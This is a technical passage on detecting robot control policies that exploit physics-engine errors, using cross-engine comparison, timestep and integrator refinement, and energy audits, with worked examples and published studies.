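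The linear model replaces the circular limit on friction with a square one, so each of two horizontal directions has its own limit. With a normal force of 100 N and μ = 0.5, friction can reach 50 N along either axis and 71 N along the diagonal. A robot that pushes off diagonally can therefore get 41% more grip than the circular limit allows. In a test by Le Lidec and colleagues, a cube sliding straight ahead drifted sideways because of the square limit.

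The cone model allows a pushing force between separating surfaces if they are also sliding. A sliding body therefore floats above the surface by about timestep × μ × sliding speed, which is 1 mm at 1 m/s with μ = 0.5 and a 2 ms timestep. MuJoCo also softens friction to make the calculation easier, which Le Lidec and colleagues say has no physical justification. This softening can make an object creep when it should stay still.

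Engines that use the same type of model can still behave differently. Bullet, ODE and DART all use linear models, but in SimBenchmark's friction test Bullet did best, while ODE and DART couldn't reproduce the correct sliding at all. The test used engine versions that are now old. The testers were also comparing the other engines with their own, RaiSim, but RaiSim didn't perform best.

Engines may also share a weakness in the solver. Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART have all used projected Gauss–Seidel by default, a method that corrects one contact at a time and repeats. Each correction disturbs the other contacts, and the solver may reach its iteration limit before it settles. This happened when Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube. That mass ratio is extreme, but accuracy fell steadily as the ratio increased. All four engines could therefore be inaccurate when a heavy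 arm presses on a light bottle cap.

Le Lidec and colleagues also tested how much the contact model matters for walking. They implemented the models in one program so that nothing else differed. A simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, then walked under a controller that replans continually. On flat ground with μ = 0.9, its speed was almost the same under every model. On ground with 10 cm bumps and μ = 0.3, its speeds under the cone model and RaiSim's model were clearly different from its speed under the full three laws.

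This limits what the third premise can support. On a flat floor with good grip, the feet hardly slide, so the relaxed laws rarely matter and almost any two engines will agree. A pass there is weak evidence that the policy is free of exploits that involve sliding. If the policy can handle rough or slippery ground, a pass on that ground is stronger evidence.

### Engines against real impacts

Engines can agree with each other and still be wrong about the real world. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with measured impacts. They chose these three because each handled contact differently. At the time, Drake computed contact forces from a stiff nonlinear spring and damper, but it has since adopted the cone model.

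The first data set contained 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Acosta and colleagues started each simulation from the measured state of the real cube. For each engine, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that brought the simulated paths closest to the real ones over all the tosses.

| Engine | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
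|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |

Average position errors of 1.4 to 2.5 cm are quite good for a tumbling cube, but the friction coefficients are more worrying. A tilt test on the real cube and table gave 0.18. Bullet was most accurate with twice that value and Drake with about half. None of the three engines did best at 0.18, so a developer who copies it into all of them will not get the closest match to the real motion.

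None of the engines reproduced the bounce well. The real cube rebounded at about an eighth of its impact speed. In Drake and Bullet, the cube bounced too little, and occasionally it slid where the real cube bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. In MuJoCo it bounced more, but the impacts were too soft, with deeper overlap, longer contact and lower peak forces. Drake and Bullet share an error that MuJoCo doesn't, so a policy that relies on parts not bouncing when it drops them gently into a tray could pass in both engines but scatter the parts in reality.

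All three engines did poorly on the same few tosses, even with the best settings. Acosta and colleagues found no property that cleanly separated these tosses from the others, but many involved a sliding impact on an edge or corner. This is direct evidence against the first premise, because engines with independent errors would do worst on different tosses.

The second data set contained 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues left Bullet out because it had no built-in way to represent the inertia of the motors and gearboxes. They started the Drake and MuJoCo simulations just before landing, applied the torques measured on the real motors, and compared 50 milliseconds of motion. Both engines reproduced the main movement well, including how fast the body slowed down. MuJoCo's total error was somewhat lower (30 against 38, on a scale that weights positions and speeds),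 but the two robot models also differed in how they represented the leg linkages.

When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, its body twisted, and both Drake and MuJoCo exaggerated the twist. Acosta and colleagues suggest this is because both engines apply contact forces at single points, which can't resist twisting, while a real sole touches the ground over an area. A policy that learned to turn quickly by landing on its heels and spinning could therefore succeed in both engines but turn too little on the robot.

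These tests used engine versions from around 2021, so the exact errors may have changed. The fitting also gave the engines an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary use. Acosta and colleagues also considered Isaac Gym, but they could not adjust its contact softness at the time, and its accuracy on their data was quite poor.

### How much a pass is worth

An invented example shows how common-mode errors limit the evidence from agreement between engines. Of 1,000 policies, 800 are sound, 100 exploit common-mode errors, and 100 exploit errors specific to the training engine. Sound policies pass in a second engine 90% of the time, and so do common-mode exploits, because the second engine has the same errors. Engine-specific exploits pass only 10% of the time. For simplicity, any further engines share the same common-mode errors and have the same pass rates.

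| | Before testing | Passed 1 further engine | Passed 2 | Passed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound policies | 800 | 720 | 648 | 583 |
| Common-mode exploits | 100 | 90 | 81 | 73 |
| Engine-specific exploits | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share that are exploits | 20% | 12.2% | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The first pass removes most of the engine-specific exploits, so the probability of an exploit falls from 20% to 12.2%. Few engine-specific exploits then remain for further engines to remove. Each new engine also fails a tenth of the sound policies and a tenth of the common-mode exploits, so the ratio of sound policies to common-mode exploits stays at 800 to 100. As engines are added, the probability approaches 100/900, or 11.1%, but cannot fall below it.

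A developer who believed the first two premises would count all 200 exploits as engine-specific. The estimate would be 2.7% after one pass and 0.3% after two. The second figure is too low by a factor of nearly 40, and the error grows with every engine the policy passes.

The limit depends mostly on the share of exploits that are common-mode, which nobody has measured. If that share were 10% instead of 50%, the limit would be 2.4%. If it were 90%, the limit would be 18.4%, and passing would be almost no evidence.

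### Independent programs and climate models

Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing several versions and taking a majority vote. Redundant hardware works because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this benefit doesn't automatically carry over to software, whose faults come from its design.

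Knight and Leveson tested the assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

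Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 joint failures would be expected. The excess is more than 100 standard deviations. About half of the faults found involved two or more programs, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities.

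Some of these faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. But in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that even programs with seemingly unrelated faults sometimes failed on the same inputs. Impacts on a cube's edge may be a similar case in physics, since three engines with different contact models all did badly on them.

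Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics favored, had also found that failures were not independent. They had tested only one small application, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. On average, a majority of three programs failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, compared with 70 for a single program. That is a large improvement, though independent failures would have reduced the figure to about 0.1.

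Unlike the errors in the students' programs, many errors in physics engines are deliberate approximations that the makers document. A developer can therefore often look up which approximations two engines share instead of estimating their overlap from joint failures.

Climate scientists have a similar problem when their models agree. *When Climate Models Agree* (Parker, 2011) considered whether agreement might show that a prediction is likely to be true, justify much more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure. For interesting predictions from the models of the time, the arguments Parker examined supported none of these conclusions. The models left out some of the same processes and shared some risky simplifications, so they could agree because of a common error.

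Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that agreement between models can count as evidence even if the models aren't independent. The agreement only has to be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Dethier thinks agreement is reasonably good evidence on questions with two exclusive answers, such as whether warming will fall inside a given range, but poor evidence for choosing between overlapping ranges. Whether a policy depends on an exploit is a question of the first kind.

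Dethier's formula multiplies the strength of each piece of evidence and then corrects for how similar the pieces are. In the invented example, a sound policy passes 90% of the time and an exploit, averaged over both kinds, passes 50% of the time. One pass is therefore 1.8 times as likely from a sound policy as from an exploit. If passes were independent, two would be 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 times as likely. But an exploit that passes once is probably a common-mode one, which will pass again. Sound policies pass twice 81% of the time and exploits 41%, so two passes are actually 1.98 times as likely from a sound policy. The correction for similarity is 1.98/3.24, or 0.61. Two passes are still evidence that the policy is sound, as Dethier's argument implies, but the second adds only 10% to the strength of the first.

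Dethier is right that agreement between engines is evidence, but Parker's concern about how strong it is still applies. Agreement can favor the right answer and still leave an 11% risk, which may be too high for a robot working near people. PolySim assumes that reality is closer to a mixture of simulators than to any one of them, which raises a similar concern because a mixture keeps every error that all its simulators share.

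### Choosing engines for their differences

Disagreement is often more informative than agreement. In the example, 180 of the 1,000 policies fail in the second engine, and 100 of those are exploits. A failure raises the probability of an exploit from 20% to 56%, a much larger change than a pass makes. Some safety-critical systems have used disagreement between paired programs as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

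A failure is strong evidence of an exploit only if sound policies rarely fail. If a poor match between the engines makes half of the sound policies and half of the common-mode exploits fail, a failure raises the probability of an exploit to just 26%.

Developers can also choose engines that have less in common. Suppose using a less similar engine cuts the common-mode share of exploits from a half to a quarter. After one pass, the probability that the policy relies on an exploit is then 7.7%, lower than any number of passes in the original engines could achieve. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, describes a comparable change in climate research, where scientists are starting to move away from giving every leading model equal weight. Counting engines is similarly uninformative if most of them relax the same physical law.

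Knight and Leveson recommend looking for common causes of failure and designing them out, as hardware designers do. For a policy trained in PhysX, MuJoCo is a better second engine than Bullet, because it relaxes a different law and removes overlaps differently. A colleague can build the second motor model from the manufacturer's data, and weigh the robot's parts again instead of copying the masses. The developer can also fit each engine's friction separately to the same laboratory measurement, as Acosta and colleagues did with the cube. This fitting matches a real object's motion and doesn't involve the policy, so it differs from adjusting the second engine until the policy passes.

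Writing a new engine for comparison may become realistic. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to create, and that people have started generating many versions from one specification. A new engine would avoid shared code, but it would still contain the same common-mode errors if its specification called for rigid bodies, point contacts and Coulomb friction.

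### Classes caught and missed

The same exploit can be caught by one pair of engines and missed by another.

| Class of exploit | Example | Caught by comparing | Missed by comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration error | A fast-spinning limb gains energy | Semi-implicit Euler with Runge–Kutta | Two engines that use semi-implicit Euler with the same timestep |
| Contact-solver error | A box tips because a contact point on its edge is wrong | Engines with different collision methods | Two engines that use the same collision library |
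| Friction error | A diagonal push gets 41% too much grip | PhysX with MuJoCo | PhysX with another engine that limits friction in the same way |
| Impossible actuation | A jump needs more torque than the motor has at that speed | Separately built motor models | Two copies of one motor model |
| Error in the robot or scene description | An arm lifts a 2 kg box that the file lists as 0.2 kg | Separately measured masses | The same file in both engines |
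| Missing physics | A robot spins on its heels because the soles don't resist twisting | Point contacts with a model of contact over an area | Any two engines with point contacts |

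## Rerunning with finer timesteps and a different integrator

Switching engines changes many things at once, which makes a failure hard to explain. A developer can instead keep the same engine and shorten its physics timestep. The policy runs again in closed loop with the same robot model, starting states and control rate. As with a second engine, the check flags the policy if its success rate falls below a threshold set beforehand. Two hundred rollouts of 20 seconds at 0.5 ms require 8 million timesteps, little computation compared with training.

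### Numerical error and model error

Erez and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a simulation departs from reality: numerical error, where the engine solves its equations inaccurately, and model error, where the equations themselves are wrong. For example, if the robot file lists a 2 kg box as 0.2 kg, the engine can compute the motion of a 0.2 kg box to ten digits and still get the real box's motion wrong.

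Shrinking the timestep reduces numerical error but not model error, and it doesn't reduce all numerical error equally. Legged Robotics separates the error caused by dividing time into steps from the error caused by a contact solver returning inaccurate forces. A solver that stops after too few iterations will still stop too early with a 1 ms timestep, although it may start closer to the answer because less has changed since the previous step.

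A policy that passes when rerun with finer timesteps and a different integrator doesn't depend on coarse timesteps, but it may still depend on errors in the simulated robot, such as a wrong mass or a physically impossible motor. Acosta and colleagues found that smaller timesteps did not improve physics engines' predictions of real impacts, which is consistent with most of the error being in the physical models.

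### How an integrator creates energy

A mass on a spring without damping shows how numerical error can help a policy. Let x be the distance from the rest position, v the velocity and h the timestep. The acceleration is −ω²x, where ω sets how fast the mass swings, and the energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Explicit Euler, the plainest integrator, computes both updates from the old values:

new x = x + hv

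new v = v − hω²x

Putting the new values into the energy formula gives

v² − 2hω²xv + h²ω⁴x² + ω²x² + 2hω²xv + h²ω²v²

The two terms that contain xv cancel, and the rest equals (1 + (ωh)²) × (v² + ω²x²). Every timestep therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², wherever the mass is in its swing.

With ω = 20 rad/s, about three swings a second, each 10 ms timestep multiplies the energy by 1.04. After 100 timesteps, or one second, the spring has about 50 times its original energy. A 1 ms timestep takes ten times as many steps, but each adds only a hundredth as much, so the energy grows by a factor of about 1.5. Faster motion gains far more energy. At 40 rad/s with a 10 ms timestep, the energy grows by a factor of 2.8 million in one second, which is why twitching helped Sims's swimmers.

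With semi-implicit Euler, which updates the position from the new velocity, the same algebra gives a quantity that never changes:

v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

The first two terms add up to the energy. The last term alternates in sign, so the energy oscillates but can't build up. If the mass starts at rest, its energy stays between 91% and 111% of the initial value with a 10 ms timestep, and within about 1% of it with a 1 ms timestep, however long the simulation runs.

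This holds only while ωh is below 2. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, put the contact stiffness of steel at around 10 million newtons per meter. A 1 kg foot on a spring that stiff has an ω of about 3,200 rad/s, so the simulation would become unstable at any timestep above 0.63 ms. Engines avoid this by solving for contact forces instead of treating contacts as ordinary springs. In DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, the engine updates the velocities, changes them again to satisfy the contact constraints, and only then moves the bodies. The algebra above doesn't cover the second velocity change, and Kurtz and Castro write that extending the energy guarantee to contact needs further research.

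### Changing the integrator

A developer can also keep the timestep and change the integration rule. For the same spring at 10 ms, the common rules give very different results after one second:

| Integrator | Energy after one second, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | About 50 times |
| Fully implicit Euler, which uses the forces at the end of the timestep | About 1/50 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.91 to 1.11 times |
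| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, which combines forces from four points in the timestep | 0.9999 times |

If a policy succeeds under semi-implicit Euler but fails under fully implicit Euler, the gait may be sound and have failed only because the new integrator removed energy from the motion. Runge–Kutta is a better comparison for swinging limbs and spinning bodies.

Runge–Kutta integration loses most of its advantage when a simulation involves contact. Erez and colleagues found that it made MuJoCo far more accurate on a swinging chain but didn't help on systems with contact. Kurtz and Castro wedged a small peg between two simulated fingers, slid the gripper down and let it hit the ground. The peg should have stayed in place, but a third-order Runge–Kutta method produced noisy contact forces and eventually dropped it. The positions looked accurate until then. If a grasping policy fails after a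 switch to Runge–Kutta, the failure may therefore come from the integrator rather than from a physics exploit.

Switching to Runge–Kutta can also introduce a bug. MuJoCo's documentation lists Euler, implicit and implicitfast as integrators that need the control command once per timestep, but Runge–Kutta evaluates the control law several times. If the developer has built a policy with memory into that control law, the policy will update its memory several times per timestep, including at trial states that never become part of the motion. The policy should instead compute one command per control interval and hold it fixed.

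### The consistency test

Erez and colleagues developed a way to measure numerical error without knowing the correct motion. They ran each engine with a timestep of 1/64 ms and used the result as that engine's reference. They then doubled the timestep repeatedly, up to 32 ms, and measured how far the bodies deviated from the reference. Motion with contact is close to chaotic, so two runs soon drift apart. To limit this drift, they ran each coarse simulation in short segments, restarting each one from a state on the reference path, and averaged the deviation over ten segments.

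The four test systems were a robot hand that held a capsule while the arm swung, a humanoid that fell and wiggled on the floor, a five-link chain, and 27 falling capsules. The hand test also measured the largest timestep at which the hand still held the capsule at the end of the simulation.

| Engine | Consistency | Largest timestep that kept the grasp |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Best on all four systems, by orders of magnitude | 16 ms |
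| PhysX | Among the two worst | 2 ms |
| ODE | Unstable at larger timesteps in the grasping test | 1/4 ms |
| Bullet | Unstable at larger timesteps in the grasping test | 1/32 ms |
| Havok | Among the two worst | Not tested |

All four engines in the grasping test held the capsule at small enough timesteps, so the failures at larger timesteps came from numerical error, not from the engines' equations. This is the opposite of an exploit, because the error causes failure instead of success. A policy's success rate can therefore rise when the timestep shrinks, and such a rise is not a sign of an exploit.

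Erez and colleagues disclose that they built MuJoCo. The engines have also changed a great deal since 2015, when PhysX and Havok ignored Coriolis forces, which affect the motion of rotating bodies. The test couldn't detect that omission directly, because it compared each engine only with itself and the forces were missing even at a timestep of 1/64 ms.

The 20 ms replays that locate a disagreement between engines can also be run at both the training timestep and a much finer one to show which footfall or grasp depends on the timestep. In PhysX, the developer should also repeat each replay without changing the timestep, to measure how much the paths differ anyway. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found that PhysX can't restore a state exactly once bodies touch, and that the replayed paths separate by millimeters to centimeters.

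### Reading the results

Several timesteps are more informative than two. Most contact engines use first-order integrators, whose error over a run shrinks in proportion to the timestep. Suppose a gait averages 1.0 m/s at 4 ms and 0.8 m/s at 2 ms. Halving the timestep removed half the error, so the remaining error should also be 0.2 m/s. With perfect integration, the gait's speed would be about 0.6 m/s, which means 40% of its original speed came from numerical error. A run at 1 ms should then give 0.7 m/s. If it gives 0.8 m/s, the error isn't shrinking in proportion to the timestep, and some other setting may have changed between the runs. Contact makes single rollouts irregular, so each speed needs to be averaged over many rollouts.

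The training timestep may be too coarse even if it's in the usual range. Kurtz and Castro recorded a robot, steered by a person, as it dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin and emptied the bin onto a wire dish rack. They then replayed the robot's motion in simulation with different timesteps. At 20, 10 and even 2 ms, objects rattled or passed through thin parts. The visible artifacts disappeared only at 1 ms, where the simulation ran at about a fifth of real-time speed.

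Their own integrator, CENIC, automates the refinement. At each timestep it computes one full step and two half steps and compares the resulting positions. If the difference is above the tolerance, it tries again with

new timestep = old timestep × √(tolerance / difference)

so a difference four times too large halves the timestep. This removed the visible artifacts at more than three times real-time speed, because the simulation took small steps only during hard collisions. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) shows the same pattern with an adaptive version of MuJoCo, whose timestep shrank only when a dropped ball hit the ground. An adaptive run could replace the series of fixed timesteps, as long as the policy still acts at its original rate.

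### When refinement makes the artifact worse

Some artifacts grow as the timestep shrinks, contrary to the assumption behind refinement. If a contact solver removes an overlap within one timestep, the exit speed is the overlap divided by the timestep. A 20 mm overlap gives 5 m/s at 4 ms and 10 m/s at 2 ms, so halving the timestep quadruples the kinetic energy.

Zhou and colleagues found overlaps of this size in a robot benchmark that runs on PhysX 5.3.1. When a robot put a can into a thin-walled basket, PhysX sometimes reported that the can was inside a wall it wasn't touching. Removing the median overlap of 21.5 mm in one 4 ms timestep would give the can a speed of 5.4 m/s, and its velocity typically changed by 4.36 m/s. The cause was a fixed size threshold that made the collision code treat small triangles as having no area. The threshold doesn't depend on the timestep, so a smaller timestep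 would leave the false overlap in place and throw the can faster.

The landing foot from the first section starts 1 mm above the floor and falls at 3 m/s. A shorter timestep reduces its overlap with the floor, but also gives the solver less time to remove that overlap.

| Timestep | 20 mm overlap, removed in one timestep | 20 mm overlap, removed over 20 ms | Landing foot, overlap removed in one timestep |
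|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 5 m/s | 1 m/s | 2.75 m/s |
| 2 ms | 10 m/s | 1 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 1 ms | 20 m/s | 1 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.5 ms | 40 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.25 ms | 80 m/s | 1 m/s | 2.0 m/s |

The foot's exit speed has no clear trend because it depends on where the last timestep before contact happens to end. A policy that exploits this push could pass at every timestep. The middle column resembles MuJoCo's default. Zhou and colleagues measured 1.05 m/s when MuJoCo pushed the can out of a 20 mm overlap. Limiting how fast the engine separates bodies would also stop the growth in the first column.

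Hovering is another artifact that can persist at smaller timesteps. In Le Lidec and colleagues' formula, the height at which a sliding body floats is proportional to the timestep, so refinement should remove it. But Kurtz and Castro point out that in MuJoCo and Drake's SAP solver, the height also depends on the contact damping and doesn't vanish with the timestep. MuJoCo's developers define its contact model in continuous time, so smaller timesteps bring the simulation closer to that model, including any hovering the model produces.

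### Settings that change with the timestep

The developer may also accidentally change the physics or the task, because some settings are defined in timesteps instead of seconds. In the version of Bullet that Erez and colleagues tested, a hinge's damping value was roughly the fraction of its velocity that it kept from one timestep to the next. A value of 0.99 leaves 37% of the velocity after one second at 10 ms, but only 0.004% at 1 ms. The developer would have to raise the value to 0.999 to keep the same damping.

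In MuJoCo, the time constant of a contact must be at least two timesteps. A 5 ms setting is therefore too short at a 4 ms timestep but valid at 2 ms, so refining the timestep can make the contact stiffer. Stiffer contacts can change the outcome substantially. When Zhou and colleagues started a can at 300 overlapping positions in a basket, it flew out in 5% of them with a time constant of 20 ms and in 42% with 8 ms.

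As when switching engines, the easiest mistake is to leave the number of timesteps per command unchanged, which makes the policy act too often. Action delays, episode limits and rules such as "the object must stay put for 10 timesteps" can also become shorter in simulated time. Counting the policy's actions in a ten-second rollout is a quick check, since the count should be the same for every timestep size.

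### PhySA: retraining at a coarser timestep

Retraining a policy at a new timestep is a different test from rerunning the same policy, because the new policy can adapt. For example, Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, trained a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo with a reward meant to smooth its gait. In their main result, from a single training run, joint acceleration was 59.5% lower than with an earlier method, Prompt2Policy. A repeat with three random seeds gave a reduction of 7.2%, not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

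The next tests used IsaacLab, where the reduction was 2.2% with three seeds (p = 0.71). Making the smoothness term 50 or 60 times larger gave a reduction of about 1% with five seeds (p = 0.91 and 0.87). The paper describes the first test as a direct transfer of the policy, but a larger reward term can affect a policy only through further training, so it is unclear which results came from replaying a policy and which from retraining one.

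To find the cause, Fu and colleagues trained new policies in MuJoCo with a timestep of 1/60 of a second (16.7 ms), again with three seeds. They changed the timestep and not the integration rule, although they call this isolating the integrator. Joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold. MuJoCo had previously divided each 15 ms control interval into five smaller steps, which smoothed out the spikes at contact. The control rate must have changed at least slightly, because a 16.7 ms timestep doesn't fit into a 15 ms interval, although they write that the rate stayed the same.

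Fu and colleagues conclude that integration is a major source of the gap between the simulators, but their evidence is weak. They report no result for Prompt2Policy at the coarse timestep, so the experiment doesn't show whether PhySA's advantage shrank there. That advantage wasn't reliable in MuJoCo either, so PhySA may have had little advantage to lose in IsaacLab. The fivefold rise does show that joint acceleration can depend heavily on the timestep, so an alarm threshold for acceleration that works at 3 ms may be useless at 17 ms.

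### Classes caught and missed

Refinement works best for detecting exploits that rely on integration errors or on contact errors that need a large timestep. A ball moving at 10 m/s travels 5 cm in a 5 ms timestep, so it can pass through a 2 cm board undetected. With a 1 ms timestep, it travels 1 cm per step and the engine detects the collision. In the other classes of exploit, the error is mostly in the physics model, and the policy can exploit it at any timestep.

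| Class of exploit | Caught if | Missed if |
|---|---|---|
| Integration error | The extra energy shrinks with the timestep | Even the finest timestep is too coarse for the fastest motion |
| Contact-solver error | A body tunnels or sinks in only because the timestep is large | The engine reports a false overlap at every timestep |
| Friction error | A sliding body hovers less at a finer timestep | The coefficient is too high, or diagonal pushes get extra grip |
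| Impossible actuation | A stiff motor controller gains energy because its torque stays fixed for a whole timestep | The simulated motor has no realistic torque limit |
| Error in the robot or scene description | Almost never | The file lists the wrong mass or shape |
| Missing physics | Almost never | The model leaves out backlash, flexing or heat |

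## Checking that energy is accounted for

Some errors, such as the false overlap that makes PhysX throw a can out of a basket, remain even with a finer timestep. An energy audit can detect that error in a single recorded rollout. It adds up the energy of everything in the scene and raises an alarm if the total increases by more than the work done by motors and other outside forces.

### The power balance

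Consider a leg that swings from a fixed hip. Let I be its moment of inertia about the hip, m its mass, l the distance from the hip to its center of mass, θ its angle from hanging straight down, and ω its angular speed. The motor applies a torque τ, and damping in the joint resists with a torque cω. Newton's law for rotation is then

I × (rate of change of ω) = τ − mgl sin θ − cω

Multiplying both sides by ω turns every torque into a power. The left side becomes the rate of change of the kinetic energy, ½Iω². The gravity term becomes the rate of change of the potential energy, mgl(1 − cos θ), with a minus sign. Moving it to the left gives

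rate of change of (kinetic + potential energy) = τω − cω²

The motor adds energy at the rate τω, or removes it when it brakes. Damping can only remove energy, because ω² is never negative. For a whole robot with total energy E, the joints add up:

dE/dt = τ₁ω₁ + τ₂ω₂ + … + P(outside) − P(lost)

P(outside) is the power of outside forces, such as a shove, and P(lost) is the power that damping, friction and impacts remove. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) uses this balance, without P(outside), for simulated systems with motors and damping.

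### The energy residual

The energy residual of a timestep is the part of the energy change that motors and outside forces don't explain:

residual = energy after − energy before − work by motors and outside forces

The residual over a window is the sum of the residuals at each of its timesteps. It equals the energy at the end, minus the energy at the start, minus all the work done in between.

With real physics, the residual is zero or negative. Suppose a robot's motors do 30 J of work in half a second and its energy rises by 12 J. The residual is −18 J, which friction, damping and impacts can explain. If the energy rises by 33 J instead, the residual is +3 J. The simulator must have created at least 3 J, and probably more, because friction was removing energy at the same time. If the developer calculates the losses separately and they come to 18 J, the simulator created 21 J.

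Energy losses can therefore hide an energy gain. One remedy is to calculate the energy balance for a single contact instead of the whole robot. The total work a fixed floor does on a foot from touchdown to liftoff should never be positive, however much energy the joints lose.

### Keeping the books

Most false alarms come from energy terms missing from the audit. The rotor from the earlier example adds 0.01 kg·m² of inertia to a leg that has 0.02 kg·m². At 20 radians per second, the leg has 4 J of kinetic energy and the rotor has 2 J, so the motor has to remove 6 J to stop them. An audit that leaves out the rotor records a loss of only 4 J, so the residual is −4 − (−6) = +2 J. The audit therefore raises an alarm every time the leg brakes, even though the physics is correct.

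These are the entries that developers most easily forget, with false alarms worked out for a 15 kg robot:

| Entry | What to record | False alarm without it |
|---|---|---|
| Motor inertia | ½ × rotor inertia at the joint × joint speed² | 2 J when the leg above brakes |
| Springs | ½ × stiffness × compression² | 2.5 J when a 2,000 N/m spring recoils from 5 cm |
| Soft contacts | ½ × stiffness × overlap², if the contact acts as a spring | 0.1 J when a 50,000 N/m contact pushes back from 2 mm |
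| Outside pushes | Force × distance moved in its direction | 3.3 J when 100 N acts for 0.1 s on a robot at rest |
| Moving platforms | Contact force × distance the platform moves | 147 J when a lift raises the robot by 1 m |
| State resets | End one window and start another | 147 J when a script places the robot 1 m higher |

The developer can avoid estimating the energy in a soft contact by starting the window before the foot touches the floor and ending it after the foot leaves, because the contact stores no energy at either moment. Resets can also happen during a rollout. Zhou and colleagues found that RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, sets the angle of a door directly between timesteps.

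They also had to make corrections like these in their own detector, which compares speeds instead of energies. It first flags objects that suddenly move fast after a contact, which can include a dropped bottle. Comparing the object's speed with that of a free fall from the same height removed all 20 flags in a task of dropping bottles into a bin. On 60 episodes of other tasks, the same comparison raised the number where the detector agreed with human raters from 39 to 58. Another rule covers objects that the robot moves indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot's base pushes across the floor.

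The work calculation has to use the torque that the physics engine applied. If a policy commands 60 N·m and the engine limits it to 40, using the commanded torque overstates the work by half and can hide an unexplained energy gain.

The calculated work also depends on which speed is used, because a joint speeds up during a timestep. Suppose a motor applies 20 N·m to the leg and rotor for ten timesteps of 2 ms, starting from rest. They reach 13.3 radians per second and gain 2.67 J. Using the speed at the start of each timestep gives only 2.40 J of work, so 0.27 J appears unaccounted for. Using the average of the speeds at the start and end gives exactly 2.67 J. According to Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, the error per timestep shrinks with the square of the timestep if the calculation uses only the power at the start, and with the cube if it averages the power at the start and end.

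The readings should also come from the same moment. In Reacher, a standard task with a two-link arm, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that MuJoCo had updated the joint angles but the fingertip position came from an earlier stage of the timestep. The mismatch there was only a few billionths. But if a 15 kg robot falls at 1 m/s and the audit reads its height one 2 ms timestep late, the potential energy is wrong by 0.3 J.

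### How constraint correction adds energy

Rigid bodies store no energy when they overlap, so any kinetic energy they gain when the engine pushes them apart has no physical source. The engine can also add energy at a joint if it treats the links as separate bodies and pulls them back together when they drift apart.

In several engines, a setting called the error reduction parameter (ERP) controls this correction. SimBenchmark's *RaiSim*, a page of notes on the engines in that comparison, explains that the correction applies an artificial force and preserves neither energy nor momentum. Zhou and colleagues found that Bullet pushed a can out of a 20 mm overlap at 1.02 m/s by default, and at 10.22 m/s with its error correction raised to 0.8. If the can weighs 10 g, its kinetic energy rises from 0.005 J to 0.52 J, a factor of 100.

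An engine can also move the bodies apart without changing their velocities. This avoids the kick but still adds energy if the correction is upward. Lifting a 15 kg robot by 5 mm adds 0.7 J of potential energy, and a policy that makes the robot sink and rise repeatedly could gain that energy each time.

Switching the correction off is rarely practical. Bullet did badly without it in SimBenchmark's *666 test*, which measures how far balls sink into each other.

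The can in Zhou and colleagues' recording weighs 10 g and goes from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one 4 ms timestep. Its audit takes three lines:

- Kinetic energy before: ½ × 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0002 J
- Kinetic energy after: ½ × 0.01 × 22² = 2.42 J
- Work by the robot: 0 J, because no part of it touches the can

The gain can't come from gravity, because a 10 g can would have to fall about 25 m to reach that speed, and this one moves less than a millimeter. It can't come from the basket either if the basket was standing still. The residual is therefore about +2.4 J, all from a contact that PhysX reported by mistake.

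The audit found a real physics error here, but not an exploit. The ejection made the policy fail, and the policy would succeed if the error were corrected, so this is a false alarm by the earlier definition. To find exploits, the developer has to look for energy gains that help the policy, for example by checking whether the gains come just before each stride or only in successful rollouts.

### How accurate the accounts can be

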